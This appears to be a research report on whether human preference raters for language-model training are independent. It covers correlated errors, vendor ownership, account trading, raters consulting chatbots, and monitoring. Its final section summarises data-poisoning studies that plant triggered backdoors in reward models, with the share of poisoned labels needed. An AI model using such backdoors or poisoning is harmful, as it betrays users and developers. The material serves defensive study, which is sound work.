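The majority of the same 100 people defined the right answer, so a mistake that most of them made counted as correct. The true correlation among human raters is therefore probably higher than 0.08 to 0.16, and it could be higher still among raters who work for the same vendor. It would have to reach about 0.39 for people to be as redundant as Kohli's AI judges.

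### What replacing human raters would change

Current evidence suggests that replacing human raters with AI judges would reduce random noise but increase shared error. In the tests for *TaP*, AI judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. A developer would get more consistent labels at lower cost, but the judges would mostly share the remaining mistakes, so adding more judges would correct few of them. A panel would also give little protection against manipulation, because a response that exploits a weakness in one judge would often work on the others.

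The shared errors could be better or worse than human ones, depending on the bias. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three commercial models acting as judges chose the sycophantic response in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. But Zhang and colleagues found that AI models checking one sentence at a time caught errors that people had missed. Using both might work better than using either alone, if the human raters are not secretly asking a chatbot. Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels would be more independent.

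### The data that would settle it

Measuring correlation among human raters requires several labels per comparison, and most preference data has only one. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports that in Chatbot Arena's records, over 99.9% of the prompts used to compare a given pair of models received a single vote. These votes therefore cannot show whether people make the same mistake on the same item. The MultiPref dataset, described in *ResponseRank* (2025), comes closer to what is needed, with four labels per comparison, two from experts and two from crowdworkers, drawn from a pool of 227 people.

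A researcher would also have to know who the raters were and how they worked. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that public datasets do not reliably include rater identities and often lack records of how tasks reached each person. Timestamps are more common, and could show whether many raters changed their judgments at once, such as after a vendor revised its instructions. The researcher would also need a record of each rater's vendor and team, and a right answer for each comparison from someone outside the workforce.

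A developer that had all this could compare raters who share a vendor with raters who do not. Suppose that every rater is right 70% of the time. Two independent raters would both be wrong on 9% of comparisons. If two raters from different vendors were both wrong on 11%, and two from the same vendor on 15%, the correlations would be:

$$\varphi_{\text{different}} = \frac{0.11 - 0.09}{0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 0.10 \qquad \varphi_{\text{same}} = \frac{0.15 - 0.09}{0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 0.29$$

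The lower figure would reflect hard items and any misconceptions that people at both vendors share. If the developer assigned comparisons at random, the difference of 0.19 would be the effect of sharing a vendor.

With 1,000 comparisons, each correlation would have a standard error of roughly 0.03. Each comparison would need only three labels, two from one vendor and one from another, for a total of 3,000. That is about 2% of the number in Anthropic's 2022 dataset, though hiring outside experts to determine the right answers would add to the cost.

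## Does spreading raters across countries, firms and social circles make them independent?

Nobody has published a comparison of raters' errors within and between vendors. Researchers have compared raters across countries many times, but usually to study values rather than manipulation.

### How much does a rater's country matter?

Hiring raters in many countries should stop any one government, news system or local misconception from reaching all of them. That helps most if people in different places also judge differently.

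In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive 4,554 English social media comments were. At least three people from each of eight regions rated every comment. The table compares how well raters agreed with others from their own region and with raters from elsewhere, after allowing for chance.

| Region | Agreement within the region | Agreement with other regions | Ratio before rounding |
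|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| Arab countries | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Sinosphere | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

Sharing a region raised agreement by 36% at most, and from a very low base, partly because Davani and colleagues chose many comments that had divided earlier raters. The largest gap between the two columns of agreement is 0.04. If that gap is a rough estimate of the intraclass correlation ρ within a region, five raters from one region are worth about 4.3 raters from different regions. Geography would then hardly matter for a comparison with a handful of labels, but it would matter for a large pool, because any number of raters from one region would be worth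 at most 25 raters drawn from around the world.

Country is also a crude stand-in for what people believe. When Davani and colleagues grouped the same raters by their answers to a questionnaire on moral values, the ratio of agreement within a group to agreement with outsiders ranged from 0.75 to 1.46, so members of one group agreed with each other less than with outsiders.

Differences between countries are easier to see across many answers. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (*PLURAL*, 2026) trained a simple classifier on the survey responses of 500 people from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. It identified a person's country 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But a preference label records only one choice, and people within a country often choose differently. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) surveyed nationally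 representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between chatbot responses that leaned towards traditional or secular values, or towards security or self-expression. In every country, the average participant was near the middle and many people were at each extreme.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the responses. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. However, random samples of 100 participants also produced very different rankings, with support spread fairly evenly over the top ten models. Some of the apparent differences between the smaller regional groups may therefore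 be due to chance, and some may reflect the topics people chose to discuss.

A large regional difference can also coexist with broad agreement. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined tweets labelled for sexism and found that differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variance. Yet the odds that an annotator from Africa would label a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those of the comparison group. For a tweet that the comparison group would call sexist half the time, this implies a rate of about 6% among the African annotators. The two groups would still mostly agree on clear-cut tweets.

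### Honest differences and errors

Someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss might want a response that mentions faith, or a secular one. Zhang and colleagues use this example to show that preferences can differ without anyone being wrong. In such cases, hiring raters in more countries changes whose preferences the model learns but does not make the labels more accurate. On a question with one correct answer, such as how to treat a burn, raters in another country help only if they are less likely to share the other raters' mistakes.

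People who speak different languages can still share a preference. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) surveyed participants in 14 languages about five stories and found that they consistently preferred morals written by AI to morals written by people. Recruiting in more of those languages would not have removed this preference, whether or not it is a mistake.

Data on sycophancy partly test whether nationality explains a bias. Raters in Community Alignment, the five-country preference dataset that Zhang and colleagues built, preferred agreeable responses much less than the American raters in Anthropic's 2022 dataset did. If the other four countries explained this difference, Community Alignment's own American raters should resemble Anthropic's. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, on true factual claims, those Americans favoured the more agreeable response by only 3.4 points, compared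 with 14.5 in Anthropic's data. The overall gap in Community Alignment's English-language portion was 0.7 points, smaller than the 1.5 for the whole dataset. The prompts, responses and instructions therefore probably matter more than nationality. However, the same American raters still favoured agreement on false factual claims, by 10.1 points over 375 comparisons.

It is hard to tell a bad rater from an unusual one. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings of 990 chatbot conversations from 173 people in the United States and India, and of 350 other conversations from 123 Americans. They excluded 19 of the 123 for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. *GRASP* (2023) tested whether disagreement among the remaining raters followed group lines, and found systematic differences between demographic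 groups. A quality check can therefore remove careless raters while preserving such differences, but it would miss a rater who lied carefully.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) collected 6,402 annotations from 924 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each annotation records the participant's own view and what they thought their community's view was. This could help separate personal taste from local custom, though we can't tell from either answer whether the rater is honest.

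A varied pool may even make manipulation somewhat harder to detect. Where agreement is around 0.1, as in the offensiveness ratings, a coordinated group that gave false labels on one topic could look like another community with its own opinion.

### One platform can reach many countries

Raters in different countries are often recruited through a single company. Kirk and colleagues used Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 annotators in five countries through one data labelling platform. In each case, one company could have sent every rater the same message. Requiring a common language can also narrow the pool. Kirk and colleagues recruited only English speakers, and Davani and colleagues accepted only people who reported being highly proficient in English. The raters may therefore have shared more media and education than a list of their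 countries suggests. Some account holders also misstate where they live.

The developer can cancel out the diversity of its raters, however many countries they come from, by controlling which responses they see. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models and found that, in 60–80% of cases, a set of four responses from the same model contained none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards security. Raters who wanted such a response could not choose one. When the researchers asked a model for four responses representing diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional one rose from 15% to 60%.

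### Why a more varied pool can need more labels

Suppose that 80% of raters in one country prefer response A, but only 40% in another do. The number of independent labels needed to estimate a share $p$ with standard error $s$ is:

$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{s^2}$$

For a standard error of three percentage points, a developer needs about 178 labels from the first country. If it draws raters at random from an equal mix of both countries, the average is 60% and it needs 267 labels. Taking exactly half the labels from each country lowers this to 222, because the balance between countries no longer varies by chance. Measuring each country separately to the same precision takes 444 labels in total. Sampling only the first country takes the fewest labels, but the result is 20 points away from the average for both countries.

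Individual differences also increase the number of labels needed when the same people label many items. A strict rater is strict on every item, so twenty labels from that person are not twenty independent readings of public opinion. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect by repeatedly resampling existing datasets. In one dataset, each group of raters had labelled a batch of 20 social media comments. Telling a good model from a slightly worse one by accuracy seemed to take 500 labels when the analysis ignored this grouping, but 2,500 when it kept each batch and its raters together. Three of the other seven measures also needed five times as many labels, and three needed twice as many. These figures are for comparing models, and the number needed to train a reward model could be quite different.

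### Several vendors, one workforce

Using several vendors should prevent any one owner or manager from directing most of the labels, but only if the vendors don't share owners or managers under different brand names.

Labeling platforms with different names can have the same owner. Scale AI owns both Outlier and Remotasks, as Mushro (2025) notes in *From Double to Triple Burden*. Dzieza (2023), in *AI Is a Lot of Work*, reported that DataAnnotation appeared to belong to Surge, whose chief executive would neither confirm nor deny it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the platforms that supply skilled workers to developers such as OpenAI and Meta. A developer that bought a fifth of its labels from each of these five might think no one could control more than 20%, but if Surge does own DataAnnotation, one owner would supply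 40%.

Different vendors can also use the same subcontractor, so raters hired through two vendors could work in the same building. Mushro describes large vendors that recruit through outsourcing companies around the world. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that one labelling company, Sama, has an office in Nairobi and has worked for both Meta and OpenAI.

Two vendors could also hire the same person, who could then label the same comparison twice, and the developer would count two independent votes. There seems to be no public count of workers shared between vendors. Of the 30 Latin American annotators in Mushro's survey, 71.4% had at least two jobs, and the group named platforms run by several companies. But the second job need not have been annotation, so the survey doesn't measure how many people work for more than one vendor. Mushro also recruited many participants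 through chat groups and personal referrals, and is affiliated with a vendor, Sapien AI.

Vendors that share no owners or workers can still share instructions and software. If a developer gives every vendor the same guidelines, one misleading sentence can affect all their labels. A compromised software supplier could also affect every vendor that uses its product, as the supply-chain attack on Mercor suggests.

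### When Meta bought into Scale AI

A vendor can lose its independence even if its raters stay the same. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to join Meta. At the time, Scale was labelling data for several of Meta's rivals. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, had expected to spend about $200 million with the company that year but now planned to cut ties. OpenAI was also ending its work with Scale, though it had begun to do so before the deal.

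Customers often show a vendor unreleased products and data that reveal their research plans. Their documented worry was that Meta would learn about both, not that it would tamper with labels. Still, this is the closest real case to a rival developer influencing a vendor that both companies use. The raters and presumably their mistakes stayed the same, so a test of correlated errors would have missed the change in ownership.

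Developers who leave a compromised vendor can end up concentrated at a few others. A blog post, *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, relays a TechCrunch report that Meta itself was disappointed with Scale's data and turned to Mercor and Surge. Mercor also supplies Meta's main rivals. If a problem at one vendor sends all developers to the same two or three others, each of those becomes a more valuable target.

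Scale has since turned towards business customers under a new chief executive (Dina, 2026, *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*). In December 2026 it cut dozens of jobs from the team that helps large developers refine their models. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, says the team serves OpenAI and Google, among others, so it is unclear how completely either company left Scale.

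### What happens when raters talk to each other?

Keeping raters apart socially should prevent them from copying answers and make it harder for one persuasive person to steer a group. Workers on online platforms are less separated than they seem. Yin, Gray, Suri and Vaughan (2016), in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, asked more than 10,000 workers on Mechanical Turk which other workers they communicated with. About 13% were connected to at least one other worker, and most of these people belonged to a single network of roughly 1,000. A connection could appear only if both workers took part in the study, so the true share was probably higher.

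The other 87% is less reassuring than it may sound, because the share of labels matters more than the share of people. Anthropic, for example, put the raters who produced most of its 2022 dataset in a shared Slack channel. Social circles can also include workers from different vendors. In Nairobi, people who work for separately owned firms could share a flat. Koebler writes that nearly everyone he spoke to there had worked as a data labeller or content moderator, or knew someone who had.

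Experiments show that contact between people changes their answers, though not always for the worse. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions about Switzerland and let them answer each one five times. Students who saw other people's estimates gave more similar answers and grew more confident, but their groups did not become more accurate.

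Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that influence can improve a group's estimates. Their 1,360 participants also revised numerical estimates after seeing what others had said. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group average became more accurate, because people with accurate first estimates tended to revise them less. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's estimate, which improved the average only if that estimate was on the same side of the group average as the true answer.

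Suppose the true answer is 100. Half the group says 110 and half says 150, for an average of 130. The more accurate half then moves a fifth of the way towards the average, to 114, while the other half moves three fifths of the way, to 138. The new average is 126, so the average's error falls from 30 to 26 even though nobody learned a new fact.

The same process could help a manipulator, since it gives extra weight to people who hold firm. In these experiments those people often knew the most, but in a workforce under attack they might be raters whom someone is paying not to change their minds. Neither experiment included participants trying to mislead the group, and both used numerical estimates instead of choices between two responses.

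Banning contact between raters would remove its benefits. Discussing difficult cases, as Anthropic's raters did on Slack, can reduce careless errors. Koebler reports that Kenya's Data Labelers Association brings workers together to seek better pay, mental health support and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Workers who talk to each other can also more easily notice that a manager has told all of them to favour one company. Isolating them would protect against a persuasive colleague but make a dishonest vendor harder to expose.

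A developer could let raters discuss the rules freely but have them submit a private judgment on each comparison before talking about it. Both experiments began with private answers like these, so the researchers could tell what influence had changed. If the developer kept the first labels, it could check in the same way whether discussion was clarifying its instructions or spreading one person's opinion.

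### Which kind of separation has the best evidence?

Social separation has the strongest causal evidence, because Lorenz and colleagues, and separately Becker and colleagues, controlled what participants saw of one another's answers and measured how their estimates changed. Their results support having raters make their first judgments privately more than they support banning contact between raters. The studies of geographic separation are much larger, but they mostly describe how values differ, and the differences between regions are often modest compared with those between individuals. Spreading raters across firms has a clear rationale, but the evidence for it is mainly business reporting.

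None of these studies tested whether any kind of separation between raters protects against coordinated manipulation, and no published experiment appears to have done so. Such an experiment would need to give a few raters a misleading instruction and count how many others adopted it when they shared a country, a vendor or a group chat with those raters. Planting the same number of false labels in a mixed workforce and a uniform one would not be enough, because the average would shift equally in both.

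## Are the people behind rater accounts who they appear to be?

Spreading raters across countries, firms and social circles protects a model only if each account belongs to a different person who does the work themselves. Developers rarely meet their raters, so they count accounts instead of people. An attacker can exploit this with Sybil accounts, which are multiple accounts that one person or group runs while pretending to be different people.

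Suppose that 125 accounts judge the same response. A hundred belong to separate people who err independently, and one person runs the other 25 and gives the same answer from each. That person has a fifth of the votes, and the average has a variance of:

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = 100\left(\frac{1}{125}\right)^2\sigma^2 + \left(\frac{25}{125}\right)^2\sigma^2 \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{21.6}$$

The 125 accounts are therefore worth about 22 independent raters. Yet the average correlation between two accounts is only 0.04, because few pairs have both accounts in the ring. A developer could find the ring by looking for pairs of accounts that always agree, but this requires accounts to label the same comparisons, and most preference data has only one label per comparison.

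A coordinator can also hire a different person for each account and tell them all what to prefer, as a vendor's manager could. Several people can share one account, as families sometimes do in online gig work. The developer then has more raters than it thinks, and it trusts the others' work because of a good record that one of them earned.

### A market in rater accounts

For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters used false names to contact account traders on Facebook and WhatsApp. They found offers of accounts on CrowdGen, Echolabs, Prolific and Scale AI's platform Outlier. Outlier pays contractors according to wages in their country, so a worker in a low-wage country can earn more through an account registered in a richer one. The account's owner can take a share of the pay without doing any of the work.

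The reporters advertised for someone to work on an Outlier account in return for 40% of its earnings. A man in India offered to sell them an Indian account for $25 instead. They also spoke to six people in Kenya, where Outlier's sister platform Remotasks had employed many workers until it left in March 2024. One of the six, Victor, said an account owner in Canada was already paying him half of the earnings. Another, Mugo, said he managed a team of workers but had no accounts left for them because Outlier had blocked all 40.

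The reporters never obtained a working account. They paid one seller $100, but he asked for another $50 and delivered nothing. In a separate trial, a man asked for a Spanish resident's details to open an account, and the reporters ended contact when Outlier requested a photo ID.

A 2025 Business Insider investigation also found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts, according to Briefly's digest of it, *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the journalists reported them.

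| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A trader gets ten accounts a day ready for work | His own word |
| Outlier blocked 40 of Mugo's accounts | His own word |
| Victor works from Kenya on a Canadian account | His own word and an image of the account |
| Another Kenyan worked on an Italian account | His own word and images with dates and project names |
| At least 100 Facebook groups sell access | Business Insider's count |
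| Scale AI has fought duplicate accounts for years | Internal documents that Business Insider saw |

There is good evidence that a market exists, but its size is uncertain. Traders have reasons to exaggerate, and some of what they advertise may not exist. Mugo also called himself a project lead at Remotasks, a claim AlgorithmWatch considered unlikely because the company had left Kenya.

If Mugo did have 40 accounts, they would make up 0.4% of the workforce on an OpenAI project with ten thousand contractors, but 10% on a specialist project with 400 raters. Mugo said his team could handle accounts for mathematics, physics and chemistry, so they might well end up on small projects.

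The trade also makes a workforce look more geographically varied than it is. A developer might count one rater each in Canada, Italy and Spain when all three live in Nairobi and answer to the same coordinator. Their labels can still be good, since a competent mathematician can check a proof from anywhere and, according to Victor, poor work gets an account suspended. But labels meant to represent Canadian or Italian preferences would be misleading, and the developer would overestimate how many separate parties an attacker had to reach.

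### What happened on a Google project

Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* relays what Inc. magazine found in internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme that helped train Google's AI systems between March 2023 and April 2024. Scale was supposed to staff the programme with specialists, but the documents describe contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot. Former contractors told Inc. that many of these people still got paid, and that some returned after Scale had caught them.

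A former queue manager who approved contributors' work for Remotasks said nobody checked backgrounds or verified the degrees clients required. The manager also said Scale once "dumped 800 spammers" into the team. A Scale spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before customers received anything.

The figure of 800 comes from one anonymous person's memory, and it is unclear whether it refers to people or accounts. Eight hundred careless people working independently would mostly add noise, which averaging reduces, but a few operators controlling 800 accounts could have shifted many labels in the same direction. Neither Inc.'s sources nor Scale said how much of the bad work reached Google, so the effect on Google's models is unknown.

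Some internal memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such a ban may reduce fraud quickly, but it also excludes honest raters in those countries and makes the workforce less varied. It also gives excluded people another reason to buy an account registered elsewhere.

### When raters ask a chatbot

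A rater with a genuine account can still submit an AI's judgment. Cox found several contractors on OpenAI projects who had lost their jobs for using AI. One colleague said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". A contractor who shared what they said was a termination letter told Cox they had found no joy in the work and "just needed a little boost". Mercor, which hired some of these contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

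Dismissals show that the practice exists but not how common it is, since they leave out everyone reviewers missed. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked a few dozen Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts and estimated that 33–46% had used a language model. That figure may not carry over to preference labelling. Choosing between two responses takes less effort than writing a summary, so raters are less tempted to use AI. But many rating projects also require a written critique, and chatbots have become much better since 2023.

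Many raters who consult the same chatbot become one source of error. Suppose that 30 of 100 raters submit its choice on every comparison and the other 70 judge independently. By the calculation used for the ring of accounts, the effective number of raters is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{100^2}{70 + 30^2} \approx 10.3$$

Now suppose each of the 70 raters who don't use the chatbot is right 70% of the time. On questions the chatbot gets wrong, an average of 49 of the 100 votes will be right, so the majority is about as likely to be wrong as right. If 40 raters use the chatbot, the average falls to 42 and the majority will almost always be wrong. Nobody in this example is colluding, and the raters may live in different countries, work for different vendors and never have met.

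Raters using different chatbots would help only a little, because AI judges from different developers also tend to make the same mistakes. If OpenAI's raters used ChatGPT to judge its successor's responses, ChatGPT's biases could enter the new reward model, and OpenAI would mistake them for human preferences.

Vendors disagree about how to catch raters who use AI. The rules in the documents Cox obtained bar reviewers from using AI-detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable, and require them to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even to translate. But supervisors on Scale's Google project were advised to use the detection tool ZeroGPT. Both methods work better on written critiques than on preference labels, because a choice of A over B contains no prose to examine. For those labels, a reviewer can look only at how fast the rater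 worked and which choices they made.

### Fraud for pay and attempts to steer a model

Most of the people in these investigations wanted wages. They needed reviewers to accept their work, and they had no obvious reason to care about a model's later answers about a company or a government. Someone trying to steer a model might instead work carefully for months, at a financial loss, to push its answers on one subject in a particular direction.

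Advertisements, internal records and dismissals provide good evidence of fraud for pay. AlgorithmWatch's investigation and Landymore's report on Scale's records do not describe anyone using rater accounts to change a model's views. The contractor who told Cox about sabotaging ratings intended to damage models, but not to promote any particular view.

One such saboteur would have little influence on common questions. Suppose 300 raters label equal numbers of comparisons, 73% of honest labels favour the better response, and one of the raters always picks the worse one. The share of labels for the better response falls only to 72.8%. The saboteur could have more influence on a subject that few others had labelled.

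Account fraud committed for pay could still make it easier to steer human feedback. A coordinator who runs dozens of accounts already has workers who follow instructions for money, and could sell influence over their labels to someone with a political or commercial aim. The workers need not know the purpose, because "prefer the response that praises this company" could pass for an ordinary guideline. AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether account sharing might give malicious actors access to sensitive material, and the company did not answer directly.

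Checks designed for fraud may not catch a verified rater who takes a bribe. They look for signs that the wrong person is working or that nobody is working properly, and a bribed rater shows neither.

### What do the checks achieve?

Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting work, and that it also uses behavioural signals and fraud detection. Some evidence suggests that these measures hinder people who trade accounts. Mugo complained that Outlier kept marking his accounts as fraudulent and he could not work out why. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier said the company had begun banning significantly more people. But Business Insider found supposedly verified accounts for sale. The number of accounts a company blocks is also hard to interpret without an estimate of how many fraudulent ones it misses.

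A vendor could produce that estimate fairly cheaply. It could ask some trusted raters to share accounts or use a chatbot on test projects, without telling the fraud team, and count how many the team caught. It would also need to count how many honest raters the team accused over the same period.

An identity check at sign-up can confirm that an account has a real holder, but not that the holder did the work done later. Repeating the check gives better evidence because the holder has to be present each time. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), Outlier's published policy also allows Scale to collect device identifiers. These could link several accounts to one operator, but the vendor holds them, not the developer. To count people instead of accounts, a developer would need the vendor to tag each label with an anonymous ID unique to the person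 who produced it.

On some projects, Outlier takes screenshots of the contributor's screen about once a minute and may record video. This could show a chatbot open in another window, but not one on a second device. Scale can suspend an account or withhold pay because of automated detections, in severe cases because of a single image.

Even an accurate automated check would wrongly flag many honest workers on a large platform. Outlier has more than 900,000 workers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. Suppose 2% of them are fraudulent, and a check catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch 16,200 fraudulent workers and miss 1,800, but it would also flag 8,820 honest ones, about 35% of everyone flagged. If the check flagged people for working in unusual ways, it could remove some of the variety the developer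 wanted.

Human reviewers can consider an explanation before anyone loses pay, but they cost more and can be overwhelmed. The former Remotasks manager said there were too few people to track down the spammers. Reviewers often belong to the same workforce as the people they check, so a dishonest vendor could direct both.

### The cost to raters' privacy

Measures that might establish who is behind an account also require raters to give up a good deal of privacy. On 27 October 2026 noyb, a Vienna-based privacy group, filed five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) groups the allegations under three headings: tracking tools on workers' devices, repeated biometric checks through a company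 called Persona, and unanswered requests from workers for their own data.

Some of the details come from EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). In the Dutch complaint, noyb alleges that one worker's browser connected to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and five other services while using Outlier. In the French complaint, it alleges that an analytics tool logged cursor movements and keyboard input. Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said its practices are disclosed and require consent. It said it uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately.

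No regulator has ruled on the complaints. As Rijo explains, Scale has no main establishment in the European Union, so no single national authority takes the lead. The four authorities could therefore reach different conclusions about the same checks.

Popular AI found that Scale's screen-monitoring notice relies on "legitimate interests" rather than the consent Scale emphasises in public. This legal basis requires weighing a company's needs against workers' rights, so Scale would have a stronger case if it could show how much fraud the monitoring prevents. Contributors can refuse monitoring, but they then cannot do paid work on projects that require it. The case for identity checks does not automatically justify advertising trackers, which serve a different purpose even when they run on the same page.

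Collecting this information also creates a security risk. Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits after a data breach that allegedly exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers (Bindley, 2026, *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*). Records like these could help an attacker identify raters, learn which projects they work on and choose whom to bribe or threaten. A vendor can reduce that risk by deleting images soon after each check. Scale normally deletes screen images after seven days, but under Outlier's privacy policy it can keep identity-verification data for up to two years after a contributor's last interaction.

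## How much preference data must an attacker control?

A coordinator with dozens of accounts, or a vendor's manager, might supply a few percent of a developer's preference labels. Researchers have tested such attacks by corrupting public datasets and training fairly small models on them. Their simulated attackers needed as little as about 0.5% of the data to make a model behave badly only in response to a secret cue, and up to about 50% to make it more harmful in general.

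### A backdoor in the reward model

Later papers often compare their attacks with the one that Rando and Tramèr simulated in 2023. That attack was meant to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret word or phrase, called a trigger. Anyone who knew the trigger could then get harmful answers from a model that behaved safely with everyone else. Like Anthropic's raters in 2022, the attacker wrote prompts and chose between two responses.

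Rando and Tramèr poisoned the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset, which has about 42,500 comparisons, so 0.5% of it is only 212 labels. The table shows how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters gave the safer of two responses the higher score.

| Share of labels poisoned | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
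| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

An accuracy below 50% means the reward model usually preferred the more harmful response. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, did no better, and the 44% accuracy mentioned earlier is the average for the two models. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed, so a developer who ran only ordinary tests would have seen nothing wrong.

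Getting the backdoor into the final model took about ten times as much data. After reinforcement learning, models of both sizes gave harmful answers to triggered prompts only when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the labels, or about 2,100. In this phase, the reward model scores whatever the main model writes, so the attacker no longer chooses between responses. If the main model rarely writes harmful answers, the reward model has few chances to reward them. More poisoned data helps the attacker by making the reward model more confident and, if the developer reuses the raters' prompts in this phase, by including more triggered prompts.

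A share of 3% was enough when Rando and Tramèr ran the final phase for two passes over the data instead of one. It was also enough when they poisoned only prompts about murder, though that backdoor had limited effect on other subjects.

### What other attackers achieved

A rater who only chooses between responses has less power than one who also writes the prompts. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tested the weaker case by reversing 5% of the labels in a safety dataset to make a model give longer answers. Length is a plausible target because many customers pay by the token, the word fragment that models process. After full training, the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and the poisoned model's answer was longer than the clean model's on 73% of prompts.

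The attacker chose which labels to reverse after looking through the whole dataset. When Wang and colleagues instead picked at random from the labels that favoured a shorter answer, the final model's answers were longer on only 57% of prompts. Random selection also did more visible damage, as a moderation model rated 13.7% of the final model's answers harmful, compared with 9.9% after the careful attack and 7.4% without poisoning. An ordinary rater could not choose labels this carefully, but a vendor's manager might see enough of the data to try.

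Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, found that many of those reversals were redundant. Different sets of false labels can produce nearly the same reward model scores, so an attacker can look for the smallest set. Doing so cut the number of reversals by 8–30%, to between 3.5% and 4.6% of labels. Answers still got longer, though on one dataset the effect was clearly weaker than with the full 5%.

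An attacker who can add whole comparisons, including the responses, has more power than most raters. Such an attacker is more like a contributor to a public dataset than a contractor. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this attacker could make models mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. The added comparisons equalled 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of another, and some of the attacker's responses were also used in the first phase of fine-tuning. Of 24 attempts, 18 succeeded. In ten of the twelve favourable campaigns, the final model praised its target in at least 95% of answers, even when the question was unrelated to the target.

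Two other groups attacked DPO, which trains the main model directly on preference labels. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) compared attacks with and without a trigger, using the same data as Rando and Tramèr. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) ran the broadest test, on 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters. One of its attacks made a model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration whenever a trigger appeared.

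| Experiment | What the attacker could do | Models and data | Share controlled | Effect | Did it reach the final model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Write triggered prompts and label them | Llama 2 (7B, 13B); Anthropic's 2022 dataset | 0.5–10% | Harmful answers when triggered | Only from 5%, or 3% in special cases |
| Wang and colleagues | Reverse labels, with the whole dataset in view | LLaMA (7B); PKU-SafeRLHF | 5% | Longer answers on 73% of prompts | Yes |
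| Kusaka and colleagues | Reverse labels, with the whole dataset in view | Phi-3.5-mini, Llama 2; PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's dataset | 3.5–4.6% | Answers 27–127% longer | Yes |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Add whole comparisons | FLAN-T5 (3B, 11B); Reddit votes and Anthropic's dataset | 1% or 4.6% | Praise or criticism of a chosen target | In 18 of 24 cases |
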